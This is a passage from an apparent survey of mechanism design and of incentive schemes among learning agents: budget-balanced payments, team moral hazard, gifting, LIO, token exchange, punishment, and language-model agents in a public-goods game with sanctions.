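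Their own scheme balances the budget by using what the agents believe about one another, provided those beliefs meet a compatibility condition. Each agent's payment depends on the effect that its report is expected to have on the other. For v and c uniform on 0 to 1, one such rule has the payer transfer

1/4 + (v² − c²)/2

to the worker, whether or not the job goes ahead. (If this is negative, the worker pays.) The worker does every worthwhile job and the transfers always sum to zero. A payer that reports r expects vr − r²/2 − 1/12, which is highest at r = v, so it reports honestly.

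This scheme does not guarantee voluntary participation. An honest payer expects to gain v²/2 − 1/12, which is negative if v is below about 0.41. Such payers would stay out, as would workers with a cost above about 0.59. A payer with no use for the job would lose 1/12 on average. But before the agents learn v and c, each expects to gain 1/12, so both would sign if the scheme bound them from then on. The theorem therefore need not constrain agents that sign up before they know which jobs will arise.

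#### Shared ownership

In *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987) changed who owns the asset at the start. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's sale, one agent owns all of it and the other owns none, so everyone knows who will sell and who will buy. A partner with a half share might end up buying or selling. Understating its value may let it buy at a lower price, but may also make it sell for too little.

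Two partners who own equal shares of an asset, with values for the whole uniform on 0 to 1, can use an auction to decide who gets it. Both submit a bid, and the higher bidder gets the whole asset and pays the other the difference between the bids. In equilibrium, a partner with value v bids v²/2, so the asset goes to whichever partner values it more. A partner with value 1/2 has the least to gain, but still expects to end up 1/24 better off than by keeping its half share.

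Cramton and colleagues prove that equal partners can always divide an asset efficiently in this sense, but a sole owner and potential buyers never can. With two partners and uniformly distributed values, efficiency is possible as long as neither owns more than 79 per cent. So when values are private, the initial allocation of rights affects whether the parties reach the efficient outcome, contrary to Coase's conclusion for free bargaining.

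Cramton and colleagues criticise awarding licences by lottery for this reason. The winner becomes a sole owner, and resale cannot fully correct a bad draw. They also discuss towns that must decide which of them will provide a shared hazardous waste site. Agents that share responsibility for a chore are in a similar position. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) extends the question to two parties negotiating over two assets at once.

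#### Correlated types

If one agent's type carries information about the other's, a scheme can use bets to discourage lying. Suppose a payer with a low value thinks the worker's cost is high with probability 0.2, while a payer with a high value thinks the probability is 0.8. Any payer that reports a low value must take a bet that wins 1 if the worker's cost turns out to be low and loses 4 if it is high. An honest low-value payer breaks even on average, while a high-value payer that pretends to have a low value expects to lose 3.

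Cremer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, applied this kind of reasoning to a seller facing several bidders and worked out when the seller can earn as much as if it knew what every bidder would pay. Their result concerns the seller's revenue and does not by itself solve the problem of a payer and a worker with a balanced budget. McAfee and Reny (1992), in *Correlated Information and Mechanism Design*, found an efficient solution for bargaining between two parties, under certain conditions on how their types are related.

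The bets have to grow as the correlation weakens. If the two probabilities are 0.49 and 0.51, the bet must win 73.5 or lose 76.5 to cost a liar the same 3. *Optimality versus Practicality in Market Design* (Satterthwaite, Williams and Zachariadis, 2013) lists this among several practical defects of the McAfee–Reny scheme. A buyer may also have to pay when no trade takes place. In the paper's extension to many traders, the budget balances only on average, so a single round can leave a large deficit. The designer also has to know the agents' beliefs, because the payments depend on them.

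Economists disagree about how often the method applies. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, argue that Cremer and McLean's result depends on an assumption about which beliefs are possible. The bets distinguish agents only by their beliefs, so they cannot separate two payers that hold the same beliefs about the worker but value the job differently.

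### When everyone must agree

The problem gets worse in large groups whose members must make a single decision together. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) studied proposals that go ahead only if everyone agrees, when only each member knows what the proposal is worth to them. If types are independent and some mild conditions hold, the probability that the group adopts an efficient proposal falls towards zero as the group grows. They give an example in which this happens even though everybody knows adoption is efficient.

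Suppose a factory needs the consent of all its neighbours. Each neighbour's loss from the smoke is uniform on 0 to 1, and the factory would gain 0.75 per neighbour. With thousands of neighbours, the average loss is almost certainly close to 0.5, so the factory should open. But one neighbour's report hardly affects the decision, so each can claim a loss of 1 at almost no risk. A scheme that gets honest reports therefore has to pay everyone about 1. The factory can afford only 0.75 each, so the bargain fails even if negotiation is free.

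Jackson and Wilkie found that groups of three or more could sustain cooperation more easily than pairs, but their players knew everyone's payoffs. If agents' costs are private, a contract that every agent has to sign becomes harder to reach as the group grows.

Size has the opposite effect in a market, where one pair can trade without everyone else's consent. Cramton and colleagues cite a result by Gresik and Satterthwaite that six buyers and six sellers with uniform values can realise 99.31 per cent of the possible gains. Satterthwaite and colleagues found that in a standard double auction the share of gains lost shrinks at least as fast as the inverse square of the number of traders on each side. A trader that holds out for a better price risks losing the deal to a competitor. If the payer could hire any of several workers to clean the river, competition among them would limit how much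 they could overstate their costs.

### Hidden effort in a team

Agents may also hide what they do. If two agents clean a river and share the apples that grow as a result, each may see the size of the harvest but not how hard the other worked. Holmström (1982) showed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* that no way of dividing the full output can then make everyone work efficiently.

Suppose the agents put in efforts a₁ and a₂. Output is a₁ + a₂, and effort a costs an agent a²/2. Welfare is highest when each chooses an effort of 1, which gives an output of 2, costs of 1/2 each, and welfare of 1. If the agents share the output equally, each receives only half of what an extra unit of effort produces, so each chooses an effort of 1/2. Output is then 1, costs are 1/8 each, and welfare is 0.75.

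Unequal shares reduce welfare even more in this example. Larger teams also fall further short of what they could achieve. With ten agents and equal shares, each puts in an effort of 1/10 and welfare is 0.95, compared with an attainable 5. If the agents could see one another's effort, the problem would be easy to solve, because each could keep what it produced.

*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives a full proof that also covers rules with sudden jumps in pay. Suppose all agents are working at the efficient level, and then one slacks enough to reduce output by a small amount ε. That agent saves about ε in effort, so it must lose at least about ε in pay to be deterred. Nobody knows who slacked, so every agent must lose that much. In a team of two, total pay would have to fall by at least about 2ε, but if the rule always distributes the full output, total pay falls by only ε, so the rule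 cannot deter both agents.

The team can restore efficiency by giving up some output whenever the total falls short of a target. For example, each agent could receive 1 if output reaches 2, and nothing otherwise. If one agent chooses an effort of 1, the other nets 0.5 by doing the same and at most 0 by doing less.

But the same rule has an equilibrium in which nobody works. An agent whose partner does nothing would need an effort of 2 to reach the target, at a cost of 2 for a payment of 1. Learners that begin with little effort may stay there, because small increases in effort earn no reward. Under equal sharing they would at least reach 0.75.

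Like a pledge to burn money, the threat to withhold output needs an enforcer, since both agents would rather share an output of 1.9 than give it up. Holmström concluded that a principal, an outside party such as an employer, can help by running schemes that do not balance the budget. But a principal that keeps whatever the team forfeits gains when the team fails. It could secretly pay one agent 0.6 to do nothing while the other puts in an effort of 1. Output would be 1, and neither agent would receive its normal pay. The idle agent would get 0.6 instead of 0.5, the principal would keep 0.4, and the agent that worked would lose 0.5.

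In *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, Rasmusen (1987) found a way to keep the money inside the team if its members dislike risk. When output is low, his "massacre" contract punishes everyone except one member, chosen by lot, who receives the proceeds. A risk-averse member suffers more from this gamble than from losing the same average amount for certain, and this can be enough to deter slacking. The method does not work on reinforcement learners that maximise expected reward, because they are indifferent to risk.

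## Rewards that learning agents give one another

The players in the models above work out in advance what a payment will do, whereas reinforcement learners have to make payments and observe the results. This is harder than learning the effect of an ordinary action, because a reward given to another agent changes that agent's behaviour only after the agent has learned from it, often many episodes later.

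### Giving as an extra action

Lupu and Precup (2020) tried the simplest arrangement in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They gave ten agents in Harvest a "gifting beam", which splits a reward of 1 equally among the agents in range, and let them learn when to use it. The agents also had a tagging beam that removed any agent it hit for 25 steps. Unlike the beam in Hughes and colleagues' version of Harvest, the tagging beam took no reward from the agent that fired it or the agent it hit.

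Lupu and Precup compared three ways of funding the gifts:

- **Zero-sum.** The giver loses what it gives.
- **Fixed budget.** Each agent starts every episode with 40 units that it can only give away.
- **Replenishable budget.** An agent gets one unit to give away for every two apples it eats.

Without gifts, the agents overharvested from about episode 1,500 to episode 3,500 of training. They recovered by learning to tag one another until few enough remained for the apples to regrow. The harvest collapsed in the same way under both budget schemes. With zero-sum gifts, it dipped only briefly and peaked nearly 2,000 episodes earlier than in the other groups.

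Much of this success had little to do with generosity. Learners act at random early in training, so they often give by accident, and under the zero-sum rule an accidental gift lowers their own reward whenever another agent is in range. They can avoid the loss by tagging nearby agents. Lupu and Precup believe this is why the zero-sum agents learned to aim the tagging beam before they needed it to prevent overharvesting.

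They also found some evidence that gifts encouraged restraint. They disabled both beams in agents saved at different stages of training and found that the zero-sum agents had become greedy more slowly than the rest. But the zero-sum agents still became greedy, and gifting faded out under all three rules.

### Why gifts leave the equilibria alone

Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, proved that zero-sum gifts have to disappear from any equilibrium of a one-shot game. Each of N players chooses an action and, at the same moment, a gift gᵢ ≥ 0, which the others share equally. Player i's payoff then changes by

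−gᵢ + (sum of the others' gifts) / (N − 1)

The second term does not depend on anything player i does, so whatever action the player takes, it does better by giving nothing. Every positive gift is therefore strictly dominated. When all gifts are zero, the payoffs are those of the original game, so the pure-strategy equilibria (those in which nobody randomises) are also unchanged.

Gifts of this kind therefore cannot make cooperation an equilibrium in a prisoner's dilemma, because the recipient gets the gift whether it cooperates or defects. The promises in Jackson and Wilkie's model could do so for some payoffs because they depended on what the recipient did. The proof about gifts does not cover repeated games, in which a player's later actions can depend on whether it received a gift.

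Gifts may still affect which equilibrium learners reach when a game has more than one. Wang and colleagues studied the stag hunt, in which two players choose between hunting together and foraging alone:

| | Other hunts | Other forages |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt** | 2, 2 | r, 1 |
| **Forage** | 1, r | 1, 1 |

The number r is negative and measures the risk of hunting alone. It is an equilibrium for both players to hunt and also for both to forage, and both do better when they hunt. But with r = −6, hunting has a higher expected reward than foraging only if the other player hunts more than 87.5 per cent of the time, so learners that start out unsure what the other will do usually end up foraging.

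Wang and colleagues trained pairs of learners 1,024 times in each version of the game, with gifts of 10:

| Stag hunt | Runs ending in hunting, without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk (r = −2) | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Medium risk (r = −6) | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| High risk (r = −10) | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Medium risk, three players | 7.8% | 12.1% |
| Medium risk, four players | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| Medium risk, ten rounds | 0.0% | 19.7% |

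Gifts help when the risk is high, but about four in five pairs still forage, and the benefit shrinks in larger groups.

Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to gifts reducing the recipient's risk. This does not fit their mathematical model of learning, in which an incoming gift raises the expected payoffs of hunting and foraging by the same amount and so gives the recipient no reason to prefer either. In that model, only what the giver loses by giving can make a difference.

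Suppose both agents hunt 70 per cent of the time and r = −6. Hunting yields −0.4 on average and foraging yields 1, so without gifts both agents drift towards foraging. Now suppose each agent gives the other a gift of 10 half of the time, whether it hunts or forages. Its average payoff falls to about −5, not counting the gifts it receives. Hunting without giving and foraging without giving now both yield far more than this average.

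The learning rule strengthens each option by its current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. For hunting without a gift, this is 0.35 × 4.6, or 1.6, and for foraging without one, it is 0.15 × 6.0, or 0.9. Hunting becomes more likely relative to foraging, even though it yields less reward, because the agent already does it more often. In this model, as in Harvest, the gifts work mainly by reducing the giver's reward.

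### Learning which actions to reward

A useful payment would depend on what the recipient does, and the giver would have to wait for the recipient to learn before judging whether the payment worked. Standard reinforcement learning makes that judgement difficult because it credits an action only with rewards from the same episode. A gift counts against the giver immediately, but the recipient's behaviour changes later.

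Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, dealt with this by separating giving from acting. Their agents, called LIO after "Learning to Incentivize Others", have an ordinary policy and an incentive function. The incentive function is a neural network that takes in the agent's own observation and the actions of all the others, and puts out a reward between zero and a fixed maximum for each of them. Training repeats four steps:

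1. The agents play an episode. Each recipient's total reward is what the game pays it plus what the other agents give it.
2. Each recipient takes one learning step on that total.
3. The agents play a second episode with their updated policies.
4. Each giver changes its incentive function in the direction that would have raised its own game reward in the second episode, less a charge for what it gave in the first.

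Let η stand for the parameters of giver i's incentive function and θⱼ′ for recipient j's policy after its learning step. Jᵢ is the giver's expected game reward in the second episode, L is the total it gave in the first, and k is the weight on that cost. By the chain rule, the giver follows

Σⱼ (dθⱼ′/dη) · (dJᵢ/dθⱼ′) − k · dL/dη

The first factor measures how a slightly different incentive function would have changed what recipient j learned. Yang and colleagues assume that recipients learn by policy gradient, a method that makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. The recipient's step is

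λ Σₜ ∇log πⱼ(aₜ) · Gₜ

where λ is its learning rate, ∇log πⱼ(aₜ) is the change in its parameters that would make the action it took at time t more likely, and Gₜ is the total reward it collected from then on. The gifts enter only through Gₜ, so the first factor is the same sum with dGₜ/dη in place of Gₜ.

The second factor measures how much the giver gains or loses when the recipient's policy changes. The giver estimates this from the second episode by checking which of the recipient's actions led to high game rewards for the giver. Multiplying the two factors raises the payment for actions that help the giver and lowers it for actions that harm the giver.

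A single round of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of −1, −3, 0 and −2 shows the calculation. The recipient cooperates with probability p, and the giver pays it C for cooperating and D for defecting. Cooperating costs the recipient 1 whatever the giver does, so its learning step is

p′ = p + λ(C − D − 1)

Raising C by one unit therefore raises p′ by λ, and raising D by one unit lowers it by λ. The recipient's cooperation improves the giver's payoff by 2, from −3 to −1 or from −2 to 0, so the giver's gradient is 2λ for C and −2λ for D. The giver keeps raising C and lowering D, and once C − D exceeds 1, the recipient cooperates more and more. Yang and colleagues prove that two such agents converge to mutual cooperation.

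The proof for LIO leaves out the cost of giving. With a learning rate of 0.001, raising the reward for cooperation by one unit gains the giver only 0.002 after one learning step, but costs it 0.5 if the recipient cooperates half the time. A giver that counted this cost in full would cut its payments to zero, even though a lasting payment of just over 1 would secure cooperation worth 2 to it. This is because LIO counts only the benefit after one learning step, and most of the benefit comes later.

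Yang and colleagues found in training that if k was too large, the agents stopped giving before any of them had learned from the gifts. They set k to 0 in the prisoner's dilemma and to 0.0001 in Cleanup, so the giver counts almost none of the cost. Because the recipient still gets the whole gift, these gifts are closer to an outside subsidy than to a side payment.

### Three experiments

In 20 runs of the repeated **prisoner's dilemma**, two LIO agents came close to the best joint payoff of −2 per round. They did about as well as LOLA, an earlier method in which an agent uses its own actions in the game to influence what another agent learns.

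When Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner that could not give rewards, the ordinary learner cooperated and the LIO agent defected. Their total payoff was about −3, lower than under mutual cooperation. The LIO agent rewarded the ordinary learner for cooperating, but had no partner that could reward it for doing the same. Jackson and Wilkie's public-goods game had a similar outcome when one player paid the other to be the only contributor.

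Yang and colleagues designed the **Escape Room** game to make incentives necessary. An agent earns 10 by leaving through a door, but the door opens only while enough other agents pull a lever, and an agent loses 1 by pulling it. The best total is 9 with two agents, one of which must pull, and 8 with three agents, two of which must pull.

LIO agents came close to both totals. Ordinary policy-gradient learners got negative totals because they either stayed where they were or rushed to a closed door. When Yang and colleagues let these learners give rewards as an action, some succeeded, but the results varied widely between runs. Results also varied widely for LOLA agents that could give rewards. LIO also solved a version with five agents in which three had to pull the lever.

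In **Cleanup**, Yang and colleagues put two agents on small maps of 7 by 7 and 10 by 10 squares, without the beam for attacking others. One LIO agent cleaned the river, while the other ate nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Together they collected far more than inequity-averse agents or ordinary learners with or without a gift action, and almost as much as agents trained centrally to maximise their joint reward. The ordinary learners also cleaned the river, but then competed for the apples.

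Yang and colleagues tested which actions the harvesting agent rewarded by pairing it at intervals with scripted partners. At episodes 10,000, 30,000 and 35,000, it gave much more reward for successful cleaning than for firing the cleaning beam and missing. After episode 40,000, it also rewarded misses. Its actual partner had probably stopped missing by then, so the harvester no longer had examples from which to learn the difference.

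### Why LIO works where plain gifts fail

Conditioning the reward on the recipient's action is not enough to match LIO. In Cleanup, one of the ordinary learners had a separate part that saw who had used the cleaning beam and chose how much reward to give, but it still did much worse than LIO.

A better clue comes from an Escape Room in which one agent can only pull the lever and the other can only leave. Yang and colleagues tested a giver there that calculates no derivatives. It keeps its policy fixed for many episodes while the recipient learns, then adjusts the policy based on the game reward it earns in test episodes. This giver also learned to give rewards that produced cooperation, but much more slowly than LIO, and it needed a recipient that learned fast. The derivative through the recipient's learning step saves time, but the incentives may work only if the giver keeps its policy fixed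 until the recipient has responded.

LIO provides a limited form of commitment. Once the cleaner has cleaned, a selfish giver would rather keep its reward, which is why Wang and colleagues' gifts vanish at equilibrium. LIO's incentive function delivers the reward automatically, and the giver changes the function only after seeing what the recipient has learned. But the commitment lasts for a single learning step, and no contract or court enforces it.

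The comparison favours LIO in another way. The learners with a gift action had the full value of every gift counted against them, while in Cleanup LIO had only a ten-thousandth counted against it. In the Escape Room the full value counted against LIO too, but its incentive function adjusted to this at a tenth of the learning rate it used for the benefits. Yang and colleagues did not test the ordinary learners with the same reductions, which may account for part of LIO's lead.

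Agents do not necessarily gain from the rewards that others give them. In the Escape Room with fixed roles, the agent at the lever ended up with an average reward below zero, including what it was given, although it could have had zero by staying put. Early rewards from others had taught it to pull the lever. By the time those rewards no longer made up for the penalty for pulling it, the agent was exploring too little to discover that it would do better by stopping.

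#### What the giver has to know

The giver needs the recipient's policy, its learning rule and the data it learned from to calculate the first factor. In the basic version of LIO, the giver has access to all three. Yang and colleagues also built a decentralised version in which the giver estimates the recipient's policy from its observed actions and then simulates the learning step. This version also solved the Escape Room, but more slowly.

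Even the decentralised giver has to observe or estimate what the recipient sees and how much reward it gets from the game, and must know that the recipient learns by reinforcement. Yang and colleagues argue that anyone able to give sensible incentives would have this information anyway. That seems too strong, because an employer can often see whether a job is done without knowing how burdensome the worker finds it, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem shows how much can depend on such private information. The giver's simulation of the recipient's learning step would also be wrong if the recipient learned by another method or held back its cooperation to attract larger incentives.

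### Tokens

Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe a method that needs no model of the recipient. They first presented it in 2022 under the name MATE, for Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange. After every step, the agents go through two phases:

1. **Request.** An agent checks whether things are going at least as well as it expected. If so, it sends its neighbours a token, which adds a fixed reward x to each of theirs.
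2. **Response.** Each neighbour checks whether its own reward plus the token is at least as good as it expected. If so, it sends back +x. If not, it sends back −x.

In one version of the check, an agent adds its current reward to the discounted value it predicts for its next situation, then subtracts the value it predicted for the present one. This requires only the agent's own rewards and predictions. A defector that thanks the agent it has just exploited gets a penalty in return, whereas agents using plain gifts or LIO can only reward one another.

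Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, work out how the tokens change a prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs used above and x = 1, the game becomes:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | −2, −1 |
| **Defect** | −1, −2 | −2, −2 |

Cooperating now weakly dominates defecting. In the transfer between a cooperator and a defector, one agent gains what the other loses, but when both cooperate, each gains 2 that isn't deducted from anyone. A simulation can simply create this extra reward, but if firms used the scheme, somebody would have to fund the tokens.

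Phan and colleagues report that MATE achieved significantly more cooperation than earlier methods of mutual reward in three kinds of social dilemma. It needs only local communication, while LIO's incentive function takes in the actions of every other agent. But someone has to choose the token value x, which *MEDIATE* (2024) calls a central limitation. If every payoff in the example were ten times as large, a token of 1 would change little: cooperating against a defector would yield −29 and defecting −20. Mizuno, Namikoshi and Sakurai, in *Social Influence-Based Mutual Acknowledgement Token Exchange (Student Abstract)*, let the token value vary during training and report better results than MATE with four agents.

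### Shares in one another's rewards

Agents can also trade shares in their rewards, so that each earns part of what the other earns. Suppose the two players in the same prisoner's dilemma swap a fraction s of their payoffs. A lone defector then gets −3s instead of 0, and the player it exploits gets −3 + 3s instead of −3. Once s exceeds one third, cooperating is the better choice whatever the other player does. Each player can therefore keep almost two thirds of its own reward. The swap doesn't change the total payoff from any pair of actions.

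A smaller transfer leaves each agent with more of its original incentive to do its own work well. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) studies the smallest transfer needed to resolve a dilemma.

The calculation assumes that the players have already swapped. Phan and colleagues describe earlier work in which learners make such deals themselves. Each learner chooses a market action along with each ordinary action, and a central market redistributes rewards accordingly. They consider this impractical for large groups, because each agent has to choose among joint market actions, whose number grows exponentially. The market also needs a trusted operator that can see and redirect everyone's rewards.

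### When the size of rewards changes

Altmann and colleagues tested how LIO and MATE perform when the size of rewards changes during training but the dilemma stays the same. In four separate schedules, they gradually multiplied all rewards by up to five, shrank them towards zero, raised them in steps to more than ten times their original size, or made them fluctuate. They used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a version of Harvest with twelve agents, and a game with two or four agents in which an agent that takes a coin of another agent's colour gains 1 and the other agent loses 2.

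LIO maintained cooperation in the coin game with four agents, but cooperation fell markedly in the other games. One likely reason is the cap on the rewards its agents can give. Yang and colleagues set the maximum in the prisoner's dilemma at 3, which is more than the 1 that a recipient gives up by cooperating. If all payoffs grow fivefold, the recipient gives up 5, which is more than the maximum reward can offset.

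MATE was among the best methods with constant rewards, including in Harvest with twelve agents. With changing rewards, it performed as well only in Harvest under the gradual increase. In some of the other tests, it did worse than learners with no incentives.

DRIVE, a rival method introduced with these tests, held up under all four schedules except for brief dips when rewards fluctuated close to zero. Several of its designers had also worked on MATE. In DRIVE, an agent that is doing at least as well as expected reports its reward to its neighbours, and each neighbour replies with the difference between its own recent average reward and the reported one. The agents then adjust their rewards by these differences. In a prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector and the cooperator it exploits swap payoffs, so the defector gets −3 and the cooperator gets 0. The transfer grows and shrinks with the rewards,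 so nobody has to choose its size.

DRIVE depends on honest reports. Altmann and colleagues concede that an agent could send false replies and impose undeserved penalties on its neighbours. By their formula, lying also benefits the liar when there are two agents. If it understates its average by 1, it gains 1 and the other agent loses 1, so a learner that could choose its replies would have an incentive to lie.

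## Punishment between agents

An agent that rewards others for cooperating has to keep rewarding them for as long as they cooperate. A sanction, a penalty that one agent imposes on another, causes losses only when somebody defects. But then both the punisher and its target usually lose, and nobody receives what they lose.

### A sanction in numbers

Suppose four players each have 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common pool. The pool grows by a factor of 1.6 and all four share it equally, so a player who contributes c gets

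20 − c + 1.6 × (sum of all contributions) / 4

A token in the pool yields 1.6 for the group but only 0.4 for the player who put it there, so each player does best by contributing nothing. When punishment is added, players can see one another's contributions and spend tokens to punish, and each token spent takes 3 from its target. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same multiplier and the same 3-to-1 punishment ratio in a game for seven language-model agents.

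| | Free-rider | Each contributor | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All contribute 20 | – | 32 | 128 |
| One contributes nothing | 44 | 24 | 116 |
| The other three each spend 2 to punish it | 26 | 22 | 92 |
| A contract makes it pay 6 to each of the others | 26 | 30 | 116 |
| Nobody contributes | 20 | – | 80 |

A player gains 12 tokens by free-riding, so a loss of 18 is enough to deter it. The punishment and the contract both take 18 from the free-rider, but the punishment also costs the other players 6, and all 24 tokens disappear.

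Punishment has one clear advantage over a contract, because a player who intends to free-ride can refuse to sign a contract but cannot opt out of being punished. However, contributors cannot opt out either. If they lose the same 18 as free-riders, free-riding is again better by 12 and the punishment deters nobody.

### Leaving the punishing to others

Once the free-rider has received 44, a contributor ends up with 22 if it punishes and 24 if it doesn't. If the game ends there, no contributor has a reason to punish, so the threat of punishment is not credible.

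In a repeated game, punishing a free-rider can benefit the punisher. A single contributor could spend 5 tokens to take 15 from the free-rider, and if the free-rider then contributed, the punisher would gain 8 in every later round. But the other two contributors would gain the same 8 without spending anything, so each prefers that someone else punishes. This problem is called second-order free-riding, and it gets worse in larger groups. With seven players, deterring a free-rider takes 6 tokens, and each of the others gains only 4.6 per round if the free-rider starts contributing.

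Players could also punish those who fail to punish, but then someone has to punish those who fail to do that. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) describes one way to stop this regress. Everyone contributes to a punishment fund before the game, so it is clear who has not contributed even if nobody defects.

People often pay to punish free-riders. Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, found that contributions declined over repeated rounds without punishment, but held steady or rose when players could pay to punish one another. Some people punished even when the groups changed every round, so they could expect little benefit if a free-rider later contributed more.

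In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a similar game in cities around the world. In some cities, many participants punished people who had contributed more than they had, possibly in revenge for earlier punishment. Punishment did much less to increase cooperation in those cities. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* notes that informal rules about how to punish also vary substantially between societies.

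### Language models with a choice of institution

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted an experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006), in which people chose between a group with sanctions and a group without. Many people avoided the group with sanctions at first, but nearly all of them eventually joined it.

In the version for language models, seven agents play 15 rounds. In each round, an agent picks a group and contributes to that group's pool. Members of the group that allows sanctions can then spend up to 20 further tokens on one another. Each token spent either takes 3 tokens from another agent or gives that agent 1. The prompts contain the rules but no goal. The agents cannot send messages, and their labels change every round, so they cannot recognise one another.

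The table covers four conventional models and five versions of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The human share in the group with sanctions comes only from the final rounds.

| | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Punishments per reward | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People** (Gürerk and colleagues) | 18.3 | 92.9% | 1.66 | – |
| **Conventional models** | | | | |
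| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| **Reasoning models** | | | | |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
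| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

On average, every conventional model contributed more than every reasoning model. No conventional model contributed 5 tokens or fewer, whereas o1-mini did so 69 per cent of the time. People punished more often than they rewarded, but all the models did the opposite.

High contributions did not always mean high payoffs. Each contributed token adds 0.6 to the group's total payoff, a token spent on a reward only moves payoff between agents, and a token spent on punishment reduces the total by 4. GPT-4o hardly ever punished, and it earned more than Llama despite contributing 5 fewer tokens. At high effort, o3-mini contributed 12.6 tokens but earned 37, less than the 40 each agent would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. GPT-4o-mini, a conventional model, earned less than three of the reasoning models, although Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues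 say the conventional models consistently earned more.

The researchers conclude that reasoning tends to make models less cooperative. Models whose contributions collapsed appealed to Nash equilibrium or the benefits of free-riding more often than cooperative models did, which fits this view. The contrast between Llama and o1-mini persisted when the researchers changed the game's parameters and the wording of the prompt.

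But o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning effort. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, and o1-preview and the high-effort version of o3-mini had only one run each, while the others had five. The experiment shows that these models differed, but it is weaker evidence that reasoning caused the difference. The runs date from early 2025, and later models may behave differently. GPT-4o also defected less than newer models in Tewolde and colleagues' tests.

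### Learners that get paid to punish

Reinforcement learners have no initial preference for punishing free-riders, so they need a reward for doing it. Dasgupta and Musolesi tested how much difference this reward makes. Five agents play a prisoner's dilemma in pairs, ten rounds at a time, and may punish after each round. Punishing subtracts 10 from the punisher's reward and 3 from the target's. If the target had defected, the simulation gives the punisher 7 under one scheme, a net loss of 3, and 12 under the other, a net gain of 2.

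When punishing left an agent with a net loss, the agents never learned to punish and no population reached cooperation. This held even when punishing a defector improved an agent's public reputation and agents could choose their partners by reputation. When punishing brought a net gain, every population learned to cooperate. In this experiment, the second-order problem disappeared only when an outsider rewarded agents for punishing.

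Dasgupta and Musolesi then compared direct punishment, which comes from an agent's own partner, with third-party punishment by an agent outside the pair. They ran each arrangement 20 times with the profitable scheme:

- **Direct punishment.** Agents punished many cooperators at first. After about 140 episodes they learned to single out defectors, and cooperation rose sharply around episode 350. As defection declined so did punishment, and some defection remained.
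- **Third-party punishment.** Cooperation rose sooner and went higher, but the agents never stopped punishing cooperators, so they earned less in total than under direct punishment.
- **Both.** Cooperation was fastest and highest, but total reward was lowest because every interaction brought twice as many chances to punish someone by mistake.

*Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents*, by Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien, avoids the need for an outside subsidy by making the punished player pay the punisher. Two players each choose whether to cooperate and, at the same time, name an action to penalise. If the other player takes that action, it pays the punisher 2. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.5 and the cooperator gets −0.5.

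Across 100 runs, some pairs of learners without penalties ended in mutual defection, while learners with penalties consistently cooperated after about 500 steps. Penalties also improved results in Chicken, but there was little room for improvement in the stag hunt. Schmid and colleagues also report significantly more cooperation with penalties in groups of up to 128 agents, which they paired at random for the penalties.

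The reason this worked is unclear, because players can also profit from penalising cooperation. A player whose partner always cooperates gains 2 a round by doing so. The partner can avoid the penalty by defecting, but the player can then penalise defection instead. When played once, this game has only one equilibrium, in which each player cooperates with probability one half. The steady cooperation therefore probably came from how these learners explored, and agents that explored more might have learned to exploit cooperators.

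*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026) tries to make punishment less wasteful. Worse defections bring larger penalties, and the probability that an agent punishes a defector again equals the share of past periods in which its penalties were followed by less defection. This reduces the reward an agent loses by punishing others that don't respond. It could also encourage agents to keep defecting, since those that persist through the early penalties will face fewer later.

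### How a pointless rule helped agents learn a useful one

Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that their third-party punishers kept making mistakes because cooperation rose so fast that the punishers met too few defectors to learn from. If punishing is a skill that takes practice, a rule that agents often break might help them learn to enforce other rules. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) found such an effect in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*.

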